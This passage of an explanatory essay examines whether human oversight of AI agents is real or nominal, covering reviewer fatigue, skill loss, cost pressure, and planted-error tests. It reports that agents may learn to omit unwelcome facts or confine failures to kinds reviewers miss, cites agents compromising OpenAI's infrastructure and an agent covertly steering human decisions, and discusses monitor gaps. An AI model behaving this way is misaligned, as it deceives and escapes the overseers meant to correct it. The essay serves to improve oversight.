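| 7 less experienced doctors (Pedersen and colleagues) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The less experienced doctors found more polyps while using the AI. After adjustment for other differences, neither group was significantly better or worse at the end than at the beginning. The AI seems to have helped doctors while they used it, without changing their underlying skill.

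The Norwegian trial has the stronger design because its comparison was planned in advance and followed the same doctors through all three phases. But it can't rule out a modest loss of skill. For the experienced doctors, its margin of error includes a drop of about five percentage points, nearly as large as the drop in the Polish study. It also would not detect a decline in spotting polyps smaller than 5 mm, and some of the less experienced doctors did very few examinations in the last phase.

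Both results could be right. The Polish doctors had the AI on some days and not on others, so they may have got used to waiting for a mark on the screen and relaxed when none appeared. That would be a lapse of attention, which might disappear if the AI were permanently removed. The evidence so far makes skill loss a reasonable worry but doesn't establish it.

It is also unclear how well the colonoscopy results apply to approving orders. The doctors still moved the camera and inspected the intestine themselves when the AI was on. The employee no longer orders anything, so she gets much less practice than they did, and her skills might fade faster.

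Developers describe something similar. One told Dhanorkar and colleagues about spending a long time working out what the agent's code did while trying to make a very small change, such as to a font size. In a survey for *Hedwig* (2026), a paper on how to supervise coding agents, 12 of 21 experienced users worried about losing their understanding of their own software, and 13 worried about subtle faults that pass review. Nobody tested whether these users had become worse at reviewing.

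People who start work after the AI arrives may never learn the job. In TechTarget's *Human-in-the-loop shouldn't rubber-stamp decisions*, the industry analyst Fern Halper gives the example of call centres where AI takes the easy calls and passes the difficult ones to people. New staff used to learn on the easy calls. Likewise, if the shop's employee leaves, her replacement will have to judge orders without ever having placed one.

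### When approvals become training data

The employee's clicks may also affect the AI. Developers commonly train language models on people's reactions to their output and often judge agents by whether users approve of the result. Mitchell and colleagues argue that careless approvals could therefore make later systems harder to oversee.

Suppose the AI can write a summary of the cheap heater that either mentions its safety record or leaves it out, and the employee rejects the heater whenever she knows about the record. If she looks up the record herself for 5% of orders, the summary that leaves it out gets her approval 95% of the time, while the one that mentions it never does. If she looked it up for 90% of orders, leaving it out would work only 10% of the time.

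Training that rewards approval would favour the less informative summary in both cases, but the reward for leaving out the record is 9.5 times as large when she rarely checks. Only a reviewer who checks can give the AI a worse mark for hiding a problem than for admitting it, which could reverse the incentive.

Approval can become routine without anyone intending it, whenever developers use approval as a measure of good work and the two differ. A tired reviewer prefers confident, simple plans that are easy to skim, so later versions of the AI produce more of them, and the next reviewer finds even less to question. Mitchell and colleagues also describe a worse possibility, in which an agent learns which kinds of failure people tend to miss and limits its failures to those.

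Their position paper argues for a view and doesn't report an experiment of its own. They summarise that view as "oversight degrades the overseer", and they want developers and employers to take reviewers' attention and skills as seriously as the agent's abilities. The evidence they cite supports parts of the feedback loop. For example, research has found that people prefer and trust models that agree with them more often than other people would. But they call the loop "potential" and haven't measured it in a real system.

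Whether this happens depends on how developers use the data. Some Claude Code users have agreed to let Anthropic train on their sessions, so careless approvals could end up in the training data. That doesn't show that Anthropic treats an approval as a sign of good work. Developers can also learn from what happens later, such as a program crashing or a customer returning the tea. These signals would correct some bad approvals but would help least with harm that takes years to appear.

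Developers have also begun to replace human ratings with ratings by other AI models, which makes the employee's clicks less important. Mitchell and colleagues think it also makes human feedback a less reliable way to correct the system, because the system receives less of it.

### Fewer approvals, more interruptions

People may adapt to AI agents, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that people evaluate a search engine's results, whereas they have to authorise an agent's actions, often while a longer plan is already under way. They also think agents are changing too fast for people to keep up. This is a fair reason not to count on adaptation, but some users already seem to be changing how they supervise agents.

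Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compares new and experienced users of Claude Code. People who had used it fewer than 50 times let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, this had risen to more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (single stretches of work by the agent) compared with about 5% for new users, so approving less by hand may not mean they had become careless.

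Anthropic suggests that experienced users have changed how they supervise the AI. This amounts to moving from "in the loop", where a person approves each action, to "on the loop", where a person monitors the work and steps in when needed. New users have little reason to interrupt because they have already approved each action.

This could easily improve supervision. If the shop's employee no longer had to click 100 times an hour, she could spend 20 minutes on one strange order. It is also closer to what many users want. In the *Hedwig* survey, 11 of 21 users wanted the agent to check in at important milestones, and two wanted check-ins only when something risky or unexpected came up.

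A lot of careful supervision also happens before the agent starts. The developers Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed wrote standing instructions, listed things the agent must never delete, and divided large jobs into pieces small enough to check. Some also reviewed the results thoroughly. One read and approved every line because colleagues would rely on that developer to know exactly how the code worked. In a 2026 incident involving the UK AI Security Institute, a human reviewer rejected a harmful contribution from an AI agent.

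Still, a user who interrupts an agent hasn't necessarily caught a dangerous mistake. The most common reason, in 32% of cases, was to give the agent missing technical information or correct it. In another 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. (Claude itself sorted the reasons into categories.) That someone stops a slow agent is little evidence that they would notice a harmful one.

The rise from 5% to 9% may also be partly a result of the company counting interruptions per turn. If experienced users give the agent longer jobs, they have more time to interrupt each turn. With turns 1.8 times as long, they would interrupt 9% of turns even if they stepped in no more often per minute than beginners. Also, people who have used Claude Code 750 times chose to keep using it, so even as beginners they may have supervised it differently from people who stopped.

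Some developers found that interrupting an agent to correct it rarely got it back on track, and one developer usually stopped it, rewrote the instructions and started again. Most of those interviewed seldom watched their agents work. They noticed trouble from rough signs, such as a job taking unusually long. Dhanorkar and colleagues suspect this was good enough because the jobs were small and the developers could check the results afterwards.

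Longer jobs will put more strain on this approach. In Claude Code, the longest turns, about one in 1,000, grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between autumn 2025 and January 2026. Anthropic also examined agents that other companies had built on its models. People were involved in some way in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but in only 67% of actions on the most complex, such as finding unknown security flaws.

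## Why organisations reduce the human role

The employee who approves orders for 20 shops can lose her influence through fatigue and habit. The owner can also take it away without meaning to, by making a series of sensible changes that save time and money.

Suppose a food business employs a woman to check the 800 orders its AI places each day. The owner first lets orders under $50 go through unchecked, because a mistake on a small order costs less than checking for it. That removes 60% of her orders. Then a second AI screens the other 320 and sends her only the 16 that look unusual. Because fresh food runs out while orders wait, the owner later lets any order go ahead if she hasn't looked at it within an hour. By now she has other duties, so she gets to about half of the 16 in time.

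She now decides eight orders a day, 1% of the total, though her job title hasn't changed. Nobody ever proposed giving the AI control of 99% of purchases, but the owner had a good reason for each change that led to it.

This may not be much of a loss, depending on which eight orders reach her and whether she was catching anything among the other 792. But the owner would have to investigate to find out, whereas her wages appear in the accounts every month.

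### What a reviewer costs

In *Where AI agents pay off*, the consulting firm McKinsey estimates that when a bank uses an AI agent for customer service, human oversight often makes up 70 to 75% of the costs that vary with the amount of work. Tokens, the small units of text by which AI companies charge, make up only 20 to 25%. When agents open accounts for new customers, McKinsey expects specialists to review 10 to 20% of cases.

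If oversight takes 73 cents of each dollar spent and tokens take 23, halving the token bill saves about 11 cents, while halving oversight saves about 36. A manager looking for savings therefore has good reason to start with the reviewers. McKinsey advises companies to redesign work so that fewer cases need a person, and to simplify the remaining reviews.

These are a consulting firm's estimates for one kind of work, and writing code uses far more tokens. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the median researcher uses more than $600 worth of AI a day, at the prices the company charges customers.

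Oversight also looks expensive partly because everything else has become cheap. In one of McKinsey's examples, the total cost of opening a bank account falls from $50–150 to $10–30, even with two to four teams of people overseeing the agents. The bank could keep all those people and still save most of the money, but they would then be the largest cost left to cut.

### When output outgrows review

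Reviewers also slow the work down, and this matters more as the AI gets faster. Suppose a change to a computer program takes four hours to write and one hour to review. If AI makes the writing ten times as fast, the whole job drops from five hours to 84 minutes, 60 of which are review. Speeding up the writing further would save at most another 24 minutes.

Under Amdahl's law, the parts of a process that haven't been sped up limit how fast the whole can go. Anthropic says it has run into this limit. Claude wrote more than 80% of the code Anthropic merged in May 2026, by the company's own count in *When AI builds itself*. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review has become the constraint.

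The most detailed evidence on what happens next comes from a mid-sized software company that gave its staff unlimited use of AI coding tools. In June 2025, its chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of pull requests merged per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to the code, which colleagues normally review before it is merged. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

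The company reached its goal in the tenth month. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 to 44.3 a month, and the company's total grew 3.1-fold. The number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, so the load on each reviewer doubled.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

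People at this company did at least as much reviewing as before. The total number of pull requests roughly tripled, and the number that received a written human comment rose by about two thirds. But the number that no human reviewed rose about ninefold. For every 100 pull requests before, 11 had no human review, and of the 310 that took their place, about 99 had none. The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, and approved twice as many as before without comment.

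The code didn't obviously get worse. The share of pull requests that undid earlier changes stayed roughly flat, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. The researchers take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but note that these measures miss many defects, service failures and code that will be hard to maintain. They also warn that the company was an unusually favourable place to use AI, so its productivity gain is better read as an upper bound than as a typical result.

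The company's target counted merged pull requests, so managers following it would have seen the growth in output but not the fall in human review. Late in the period, the company began approving some changes automatically, a decision that is easier to make when the measure of success shows only its benefits.

### Does the person improve the result?

An organisation might accept the cost and delay of involving people if they improved the AI's work. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. The experiments yielded 370 comparisons of people alone, AI alone and the two together.

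People working with AI did better than people alone, but on average they did 0.23 standard deviations worse than people alone or AI alone, whichever was better. On a test with a standard deviation of 10 points, people with AI would score about 6.4 points higher than people alone, but 2.3 points lower than the better of people alone and AI alone.

When participants chose between set options, the human and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.27 standard deviations. When participants created something, such as a text or an image, the two together did better by 0.19 standard deviations, but that gain is based on only 34 comparisons and could easily be due to chance.

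Whether people or the AI performed better alone mattered even more. The combination beat both by 0.46 when people outperformed the AI, but adding a person lowered the result by 0.54 when the AI outperformed people. Two tasks from one of the experiments show how this can happen. Both used the same design and an AI that was right 73% of the time.

| Task | AI alone | Person alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
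| Classifying pictures of birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task can also tell when to trust the AI. Someone who can barely tell a fake review from a real one can't easily judge which of the AI's answers are wrong.

Most of these experiments used older kinds of AI, so the results might not apply to the systems of 2026. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), by the same three researchers, repeats the review for generative AI, which produces text and images. It draws on 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier review. People working with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53, but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI, by 0.35. The margins of error overlap with those in the earlier review, so it isn't clear that the shortfall has grown.

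Only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons in the new review included AI working alone. AI agents did nearly all the work of finding the papers and extracting the numbers, and Vaccaro and colleagues checked 30 papers at each of three stages, which they describe as a sanity check. Both reviews also use a demanding benchmark, the higher of the human and AI scores. A company can't always know in advance whether its staff or its AI will do better, and picking the higher score afterwards favours whichever was lucky.

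Still, the pattern has appeared in two largely separate sets of experiments, and arithmetic makes it plausible. A reviewer might correct 80% of the AI's errors but also change 2% of its right answers to wrong ones. Her effect on 1,000 decisions would then depend on how often the AI is right.

| AI's accuracy | Errors she corrects | Right answers she spoils | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 80 | 18 | +62 |
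| 95% | 40 | 19 | +21 |
| 98% | 16 | 20 | −4 |
| 99% | 8 | 20 | −12 |

In this example, the human helper starts doing more harm than good when the AI's accuracy passes about 97.6%, even though her skill hasn't changed. That is a strong case for removing her if all mistakes are equally bad. But if each error she corrects would have done ten times as much harm as each one she introduces, she is still well worth keeping at 99%. For every eight errors she corrects at that accuracy, she introduces 20, so she prevents 80 units of harm and causes 20.

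Average performance is therefore the wrong way to judge many overseers. A reviewer who lowers the number of correct answers may still prevent the one order that would start a fire. These experiments also measure how people perform a task with AI, so they provide little evidence about whether people would notice and stop an AI that was pursuing the wrong goal.

People can add something even where AI does well, because they notice different things. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) compares human and AI peer reviews of papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. A panel of three AI reviewers picked out 83% of the parts of a paper that a human panel did, but made only 46% of the human panel's specific criticisms. The AI reviewers also repeated one another much more than the human reviewers did. About 82% of the points that only the AI reviewers raised were correct, so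 a journal would lose useful criticism if it dropped either group.

### How good is the evidence from chess?

Chess is the standard example of a job in which human help at first improved a computer's results and later stopped doing so. In 1998, Garry Kasparov drew 3–3 with Veselin Topalov in a match where both players could consult a computer. In 2005, two American amateurs with three ordinary computers won an online tournament against teams that included grandmasters. The amateurs were much weaker players than their own programs, but they seem to have been very good at judging which program to trust in each position.

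Programs have become much stronger since then. Yudkowsky and Soares say that adding a person to a chess program now makes it weaker. This is plausible because the best programs are probably at least 700 rating points ahead of the best people. Under the standard rating formula, a player that far behind can expect to score less than 2% of the available points.

The gap doesn't prove the point, though, because the amateurs of 2005 were also far behind their programs. A proper test would play one program against an identical copy that had a person's help. Strong programs usually draw with each other, so the person's effect would be hard to detect. If 90% of games were drawn and the person made a difference of ten rating points, detecting it reliably would take nearly 1,000 games. Tournaments don't provide such a test, because teams bring different computers and programs. In correspondence chess,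 where players may use programs and have days for each move, nearly all top games now end in draws, which leaves little room for a person to help or do harm.

So the claim is probably right, but the evidence for it comes more from the size of the gap than from any controlled comparison. Chess is also an unusually good case for leaving the machine alone, because everyone agrees on what counts as winning and the program has no other goal that a person would need to watch for.

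### Who leads AI research?

AI companies have begun to publish figures on how much of their own research they hand over. By August 2026, Claude "led" 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. (A Reuters report, The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, gives the starting point as 1% in March.)

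The figure uses a 0-to-5 scale that Epoch AI developed along with a list of more than 60 research tasks. At level 3, the AI may do large parts of a task under close human direction. At level 4, which Anthropic calls "leads", it can do most of a task from a broad instruction while a person supervises. At level 5, no human is in the loop. More than 90% of the work was at level 3 or above, and none had reached level 5.

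Anthropic's models made these ratings using Slack messages and other internal records. A model might overrate AI's contribution, or the records might omit time people spent correcting it. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, criticised the staff survey behind an earlier Anthropic argument about automated research, citing problems such as its sample size and the framing of its questions. The new index uses work records instead, but Anthropic is still assessing its own work.

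OpenAI reports that, over six months, its researchers intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. An AI system also made these classifications. The figure is compatible with Anthropic's, because an AI can do most of a task from a broad instruction and still need help along the way. The interventions suggest that people were contributing something, although in some cases they may only have changed their minds.

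Anthropic's monitoring figures show how little of the agents' activity people could read. In August, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on its main internal platform. An automatic monitor checked every action in advance and blocked about one in 47,000. Another system flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review and passed about 50 of them to people. If each transcript took an hour to read, one person could nearly get through those 50 in a working week, while reading all 100,000 would take 2,500 people. (Staff also supervise agents in their own projects, so these 50 transcripts aren't the only ones anybody reads.)

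### Fewer decisions, better checked

Reading only 50 transcripts could be better than trying to read them all. *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed*, by Wei You Pan in The Business Times, argues that oversight should follow risk. A large transfer to a new recipient may need a person's judgement, while an agent that assembles documents within tight limits may not. Pan would consider the effect on customers, the money at stake, whether anyone could reverse the action, and how uncertain the case is. Pan is an executive at the software company MongoDB, which may benefit if banks use more agents, but the argument is still good.

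In the shop example, the employee could catch more harmful orders if a filter chose which ones she reviewed. When she glanced at all 800 orders for 36 seconds each, she might have caught 17% of the harmful ones, the best rate among the testers in Anthropic's study of permission requests. Suppose a filter sends her only 40 orders a day, including 80% of the harmful ones, so she can spend 12 minutes on each. If she catches three quarters of the harmful orders she sees, she stops 60% of all harmful orders, more than three times the earlier share.

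Vaccaro and colleagues found that combinations of people and AI did better when the two handled different parts of a task than when both worked on the whole. This fits the argument, but the analysis was exploratory, and the experiments that divided the work may also have differed in other ways.

The improvement at the shops could disappear if the filter has the same blind spots as the AI that placed the orders. If only 10% of the harmful orders reached the employee, she would stop 7.5% of all harmful orders, fewer than when she glanced at every order. She would stop more than before only if the filter passed on at least 23% of the harmful orders.

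The owner might also keep the savings. Forty orders at 36 seconds each take 24 minutes, so the owner could pay her for 24 minutes instead of eight hours. With a good filter, she would then stop about 14% of the harmful orders, slightly fewer than before, for a twentieth of the wages. That's a sensible business decision, but moving people to the decisions that matter improves oversight only if they get more time for each one.

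The owner could apply the same reasoning again next year. Once the AI had handled $50 orders well, the owner could raise the limit to $200 and then to $1,000. Each increase might be justified, but an AI that has bought tea reliably hasn't shown that it can choose a safe heater. Legal duties to involve a person can limit how far this goes, but that person may end up only signing off on what the AI has decided.

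### Taking decisions back

If the changes turned out badly, the shops' owner could restore the old rules in an afternoon. The employee would then have to approve 800 orders a day. A proper check takes three minutes, so this would take 40 hours a day, or five people working full time. The owner has one employee, who has other duties. The business grew to its present size because nobody had to do that work.

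The software company would face a similar choice. To return to having written human comments on 39% of its pull requests, it would need about 86% more of these reviews. Or it could keep the same reviewers and cut its output by nearly half, which would undo most of what the chief technology officer set out to achieve. No rule prevents either option, but both would be expensive.

An organisation can still take back control quickly when it has to, as OpenAI did in the summer of 2026. On 20 July, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI temporarily shut down a service it used for training. For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, on its latest models intended for release. In August, it restricted the use of a new model, Astra, which might have had dangerous hacking abilities. Computing power devoted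 to models of that class fell by 59% in the following week.

But a rise in computing power for OpenAI's other models offset about 85% of that fall. Researchers seem to have responded sensibly by moving much of their work to models that were still available. The episode therefore tested whether people could stop one system, not whether they could work without any.

Several teams at OpenAI used to hold regular sessions to help researchers fix their experiments. Attendance has fallen this year, and one team has stopped holding them. The researchers may be getting faster help from AI, which frees the experts for other work. But people also learned at those sessions who understood what, and a company that suddenly needed that knowledge would have to rebuild those connections. Anthropic has raised a similar concern about maintaining its staff's technical expertise.

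An organisation also loses abilities when experienced people leave and their replacements have only ever approved the AI's orders. Someone who took over the buying from the AI would have to notice what was running out, find suppliers, compare their offers and deal with the consequences of a bad choice. The old buyer may also have known things nobody wrote down, such as which supplier's deliveries are always late in December.

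The owner could preserve this knowledge by having a person do all the buying for one of the 20 shops. That shop places 40 orders a day, so at ten minutes each, the work fills most of a full-time job. At $30 an hour, it costs about $60,000 a year. Suppose a serious failure of the AI would cost $2 million if nobody could take over, but only $500,000 if an experienced buyer could train others. If the chance of such a failure is 5% a year, the buyer saves an expected $75,000 a year, and the owner should keep the job. If the chance is 3%, the expected saving is only $45,000, which is less than the job costs.

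Waiting a few years won't show the owner whether the yearly risk of failure is 5% or 3%. The chance of five years without a failure is 77% at the higher risk and 86% at the lower. Five good years are therefore almost as likely if the buyer is worth keeping as if not, and by then the owner will have spent $300,000 on someone who was never needed.

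## How to tell real oversight from nominal oversight

The owner of the 20 shops may want to know whether the employee's reviews do any good. The most direct way to find out is the counterfactual test, which means asking what would happen without her. If the AI would buy the same things and cause the same harm, her oversight is nominal.

The comparison has to include any harm the reviewer does. Gaube and colleagues note that human intervention brings its own risks, so the benefit of blocking one dangerous heater has to be weighed against the harm of leaving nine shops cold. The comparison also has to account for how the AI responds to the reviewer. If it has learned that she always rejects heaters without a safety certificate, it may have stopped ordering them. She would then have nothing to reject, but the AI might start ordering those heaters again if she left.

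The owner could actually run the test by letting a random half of the orders skip her review. Suppose one order in 500 is harmful and she stops 60% of those. The owner would need about 15,000 orders in each half to have an 80% chance of detecting her effect. About 30 harmful orders would go through in the unreviewed half, including 18 that she would have stopped. Some of the harm would also take years to appear, so the owner needs a quicker and safer method.

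### Why the approval rate isn't enough

Suppose the AI places 1,000 orders and gets 20 wrong. A careful reviewer rejects only those 20, so she approves 98%. Another reviewer reads none of the orders and rejects every fiftieth one to appear to be checking. He also approves 98%, but on average he stops fewer than one of the 20 bad orders.

An approval rate is slightly more useful alongside an independent estimate of how often the AI is wrong. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on AI models that write and test software, argues that someone who never overrides a machine known to make errors isn't reviewing its work. Approving all 1,000 orders would therefore be a bad sign, but rejecting 2% doesn't show that someone is reviewing them, because the man who reads nothing also rejects 2%.

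The owner could instead record when each mistake is found, as *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes for AI companies. If the reviewer finds 30 bad orders and the shops find another 10 after delivery, she seems to catch 75%. The true figure is lower if other mistakes haven't been found.

### Twenty planted errors

If the owner plants the bad orders, the owner knows exactly how many there are. The reviewer must not know which ones they are, and the system must block any that she approves.

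Suppose the owner mixes 20 bad orders with 200 known good ones and gives the same set to three reviewers. The ranges in the table are 95% confidence intervals, which show how far the true rate could plausibly be from the score.

| Reviewer | Bad orders caught | Range | Good orders rejected | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 18 of 20 (90%) | 68–99% | 4 of 200 (2%) | 0.5–5% |
| Hurried | 3 of 20 (15%) | 3–38% | 4 of 200 (2%) | 0.5–5% |
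| Suspicious | 18 of 20 (90%) | 68–99% | 120 of 200 (60%) | 53–67% |

Twenty planted errors are enough to tell the careful reviewer from the hurried one, because the ranges for their catch rates on bad orders don't overlap. But twenty can't reliably separate a reviewer who catches 18 from one who catches 15, because the range for 15 catches is 51% to 91%, which includes the first reviewer's 90%. To measure a 90% catch rate to within about five points, the owner would need about 140 planted errors.

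False alarms matter just as much. The suspicious reviewer also catches 18 bad orders, but rejects so many good ones that the shops would soon run out of stock. If the hurried reviewer had rejected 15% of the good orders, her three catches would be no better than chance.

In normal work, with one harmful order in 500, the careful reviewer would approve 97.8% of orders and the hurried one 98.0%. The owner could hardly tell from those figures that the careful reviewer catches six times as many harmful orders.

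A reviewer's good score applies only to the kinds of mistake that the owner planted. For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to AI reviewers. The best system found 71 errors, the worst found 30, and together they all found 93. The seven errors that every system missed were omissions, where Litvak had deleted something from the paper. The study didn't test people or measure false alarms, so a system with a high score may also have complained about a lot of sound work. Omissions matter in the shops too, and if the owner plants only wrong prices, the results won't show whether the reviewer notices a missing safety record.

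Similar tests could be useful at AI companies. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026) proposes planting flaws throughout the work of a company's AI agents and measuring how many get past both the AI monitors and the human reviewers. Planting flaws only in the work that reaches people would overstate how many get caught, because it would leave out the flaws that the monitors fail to pass on to reviewers.

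Pistillo and colleagues work at Apollo Research, an organisation that has run such tests on the automatic checkers in Anthropic's and OpenAI's coding tools. They say nobody has published a comparable test of the people who review what a company's monitors flag. (The paid testers who mostly approved a dangerous command in Anthropic's study were using a coding tool, which is a different job.)

They would also plant flawed proposals among the major decisions that companies reserve for people, such as whether to release a model. In a trial they cite, people chose the option that their AI agent secretly favoured 86% of the time. To measure the agent's influence, we also need to know how many would have chosen the same option without it.

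### Fake guns at the airport

Airports have long used planted errors to test screeners. Software called threat image projection adds a picture of a gun or bomb to the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag, and the screener has to spot it. According to *Aviation Security*, a report by the US Government Accountability Office, American screeners who find less than a target share in a month must take extra training. Pistillo and colleagues note that medical laboratories must similarly analyse test samples alongside those of real patients, without seeing the known results for the test samples.

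Screeners at one European airport detected an average of 88% of the projected images, according to *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022). But when 51 screeners rated 600 of the images, 34% turned out to have a visible flaw or show an implausible scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The figure was 65% for images of loose items in trays and only 8% for images of bags. A high score may therefore partly reflect skill at spotting fakes.

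Screeners have done much worse when people carried real objects through checkpoints. In 2015, government auditors got weapons and fake explosives past American screeners in 67 of 70 attempts, according to Zenko's *How Not to Red Team*. Kerley and Cook (2017) report in *TSA fails most tests in latest undercover operation at US airports* that checkpoints failed more than half of a later round of tests, citing a source familiar with the classified results.

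These results aren't directly comparable with the 88%, because they come from another continent and also depend on body scanners, searches and procedures. But the gap is so wide that a good score on projected images is weak evidence that the whole checkpoint works.

Who runs the test also matters. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which screens passengers in the United States, tested its screeners by having local staff send people through checkpoints with prohibited items. When outside contractors ran the same tests at 40 airports, the screeners did worse. TSA officials suspected that the local tests hadn't stayed secret. Staff at one small airport told the Government Accountability Office that they struggled to find testers whom the screeners wouldn't recognise. The gap later narrowed, and officials credited better communication with local managers.

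Even a well-designed test achieves little if nobody uses the results. In 2013, nearly 14% of airports sent headquarters no data from the projected images. According to GAO, the TSA issued new procedures in 2016 for collecting the data. Zenko criticises the agency for not requiring local managers to act on the results of the undercover tests.

Planted targets may also help people stay attentive. People miss targets more often when they are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. In an experiment from *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), 81 students searched screens of similar letters for a rare T or O. They found 68.7% of the targets normally and 74.4% when the researchers added screens that always contained a target. False alarms stayed below 2%.

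The gain was clear only for the letter that appeared on most of the extra screens. Students found 78.9% of those targets, up from 70.5%. For the other letter, the rise from 66.9% to 69.9% could easily be chance, though students who were told after each extra screen whether they had missed anything showed signs of a real improvement. So the owner should plant many kinds of bad order and tell the reviewer the answer each time. But judging orders is very different from looking for letters, and the gain might be smaller.

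### Time, evidence, authority and practice

A planted-error test can show that a reviewer misses errors without showing why. Other measures can help explain a poor score, and they roughly match the conditions for effective oversight that Sterz and colleagues set out.

Review time is the easiest to check. A 40-line order with 400 words takes about 100 seconds to read at 240 words a minute, so a reviewer who approves it after 36 seconds hasn't read it all. A longer time doesn't prove that she read it, because the order may sit open on her screen while she does something else. Mitchell and colleagues suggest checking whether reviews take longer when the agent's work is more complex. But if the reviewer knows the owner is timing her, she can wait before she clicks.

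The time it takes to stop the system matters too. Pistillo and colleagues describe an incident at OpenAI in which an automatic monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began looking at it three minutes later, but nobody stopped the run for another two and a half hours. Measuring only how quickly people respond would have missed most of the delay.

The reviewer's evidence is harder to assess. If the AI chooses which orders she sees and writes the summaries, she may never see its worst mistakes. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates this problem in the American food assistance programme. It compares reviewing only the cases that an AI flags with reviewing some unflagged cases as well. The table shows how many jurisdictions would reach their target for payment errors.

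| Share of detectable errors the AI flags | Flagged cases only | Flagged and unflagged cases |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 17 | 25 |
| 100% | 21 | 27 |

These numbers depend on the simulation's assumptions, but it makes sense that checking unflagged cases helps more when the AI misses more. Each day, the owner could give the reviewer a few randomly chosen orders that the filter had passed, along with the suppliers' own documents. A log would record whether she opened the documents, but not whether she understood them. Mitchell and colleagues would also track whether she asks for more information when the stakes rise. Their proposal is new, and they haven't tested it.

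To check her authority, the owner can first compare how easy it is to approve and to reject an order. The University of Kent blog post points out that a system encourages approval if approving takes one click while rejecting takes several steps or a written reason. The owner can also look up how many of her rejections stood, and whether she lost pay or shifts after making them. But these records don't show which orders she wanted to reject but approved because she expected trouble. Planting an order for something the owner has publicly praised might reveal this, though she may trust the owner less afterwards.

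Finally, the owner can switch off the AI at one shop for a day and have the reviewer do the buying. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* recommends regular unaided practice and periodic tests of how many planted faults a reviewer catches without help. A drill held on a quiet Tuesday with a week's notice wouldn't show whether she could take over 20 shops just before Christmas.

### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

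A reviewer can reduce the AI's influence on her by recording her own judgement before she reads its recommendation. For a request for a heater from shop 12, she might write down what she would check and the most she would pay. If she changes her mind after reading the recommendation, the owner has a record of both answers and can find out which was better.

This is a type of cognitive forcing, designing a system so that people have to think before they can continue. The best-known experiments are by Buçinca and colleagues (2021). *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) reports that cognitive forcing in these experiments reduced overreliance on the AI more than ordinary explanations did. But people often found the most effective versions frustrating or cumbersome.

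Cognitive forcing doesn't always work. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study in which 373 participants judged psychiatric patients' risk of violence. Three kinds of cognitive forcing failed to reduce the bias from AI recommendations, and they were least successful with participants who don't much enjoy effortful thinking. Employers who introduce cognitive forcing should therefore test it on their own staff.

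Ghosh and colleagues tested a method for longer tasks, where the AI presents a plan along with a draft. They gave 214 people writing tasks and asked some of them questions about the plan before they judged the draft. Questions about the plan's hidden assumptions reduced overreliance the most, without adding mental effort. Questions about what would happen if a step changed were less effective, although users thought they were more helpful. Combining the two kinds brought no extra benefit and may have made things worse. An owner who chose between them based on what staff liked could easily pick the less effective one.

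In the shops, recording a judgement might take a minute. Doing this for all 800 daily orders would take more than 13 hours, but doing it for only the 40 that a filter selects would take 40 minutes and cost $20 a day at $30 an hour.

### Changing the job

Mitchell and colleagues propose many other changes to how agents work and how employers organise oversight. Developers could automate checks that need no judgement and let an agent finish a logical unit of work before asking for review, so that the reviewer sees related actions together. Employers could provide breaks, rotate people between tasks, and have them regularly do the work without AI. Breaks and rotation have the advantage of not relying on a tired person to notice that she is tired.

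Mitchell and colleagues don't measure the effect of any of these changes on people who oversee AI agents. They also warn that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance, and that people may start working towards the measure itself. For instance, if the owner paid a bonus for every planted error caught, the reviewer would have a reason to reject anything slightly odd. The bonus would have to account for false alarms.

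Choosing a different AI might also help. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy without human help differed by 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability, one needed people to review 39.2% of its work and the other 29.6%. With 800 orders a day, that would be a difference of about 77 reviews, which an owner who compared only the accuracy figures would miss.

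Mitchell and colleagues also want to separate the reviewer's role from any job that benefits from approval. The shop employee has such a job because she has to keep the shelves full, and she may also depend on the AI for her shifts. The owner could give the approvals to someone who doesn't run a shop, earns no sales bonus, and can't be scheduled or dismissed by the AI. In terms of the retention condition, the AI may still do better without a strict reviewer, but it would no longer decide whether the reviewer stays.

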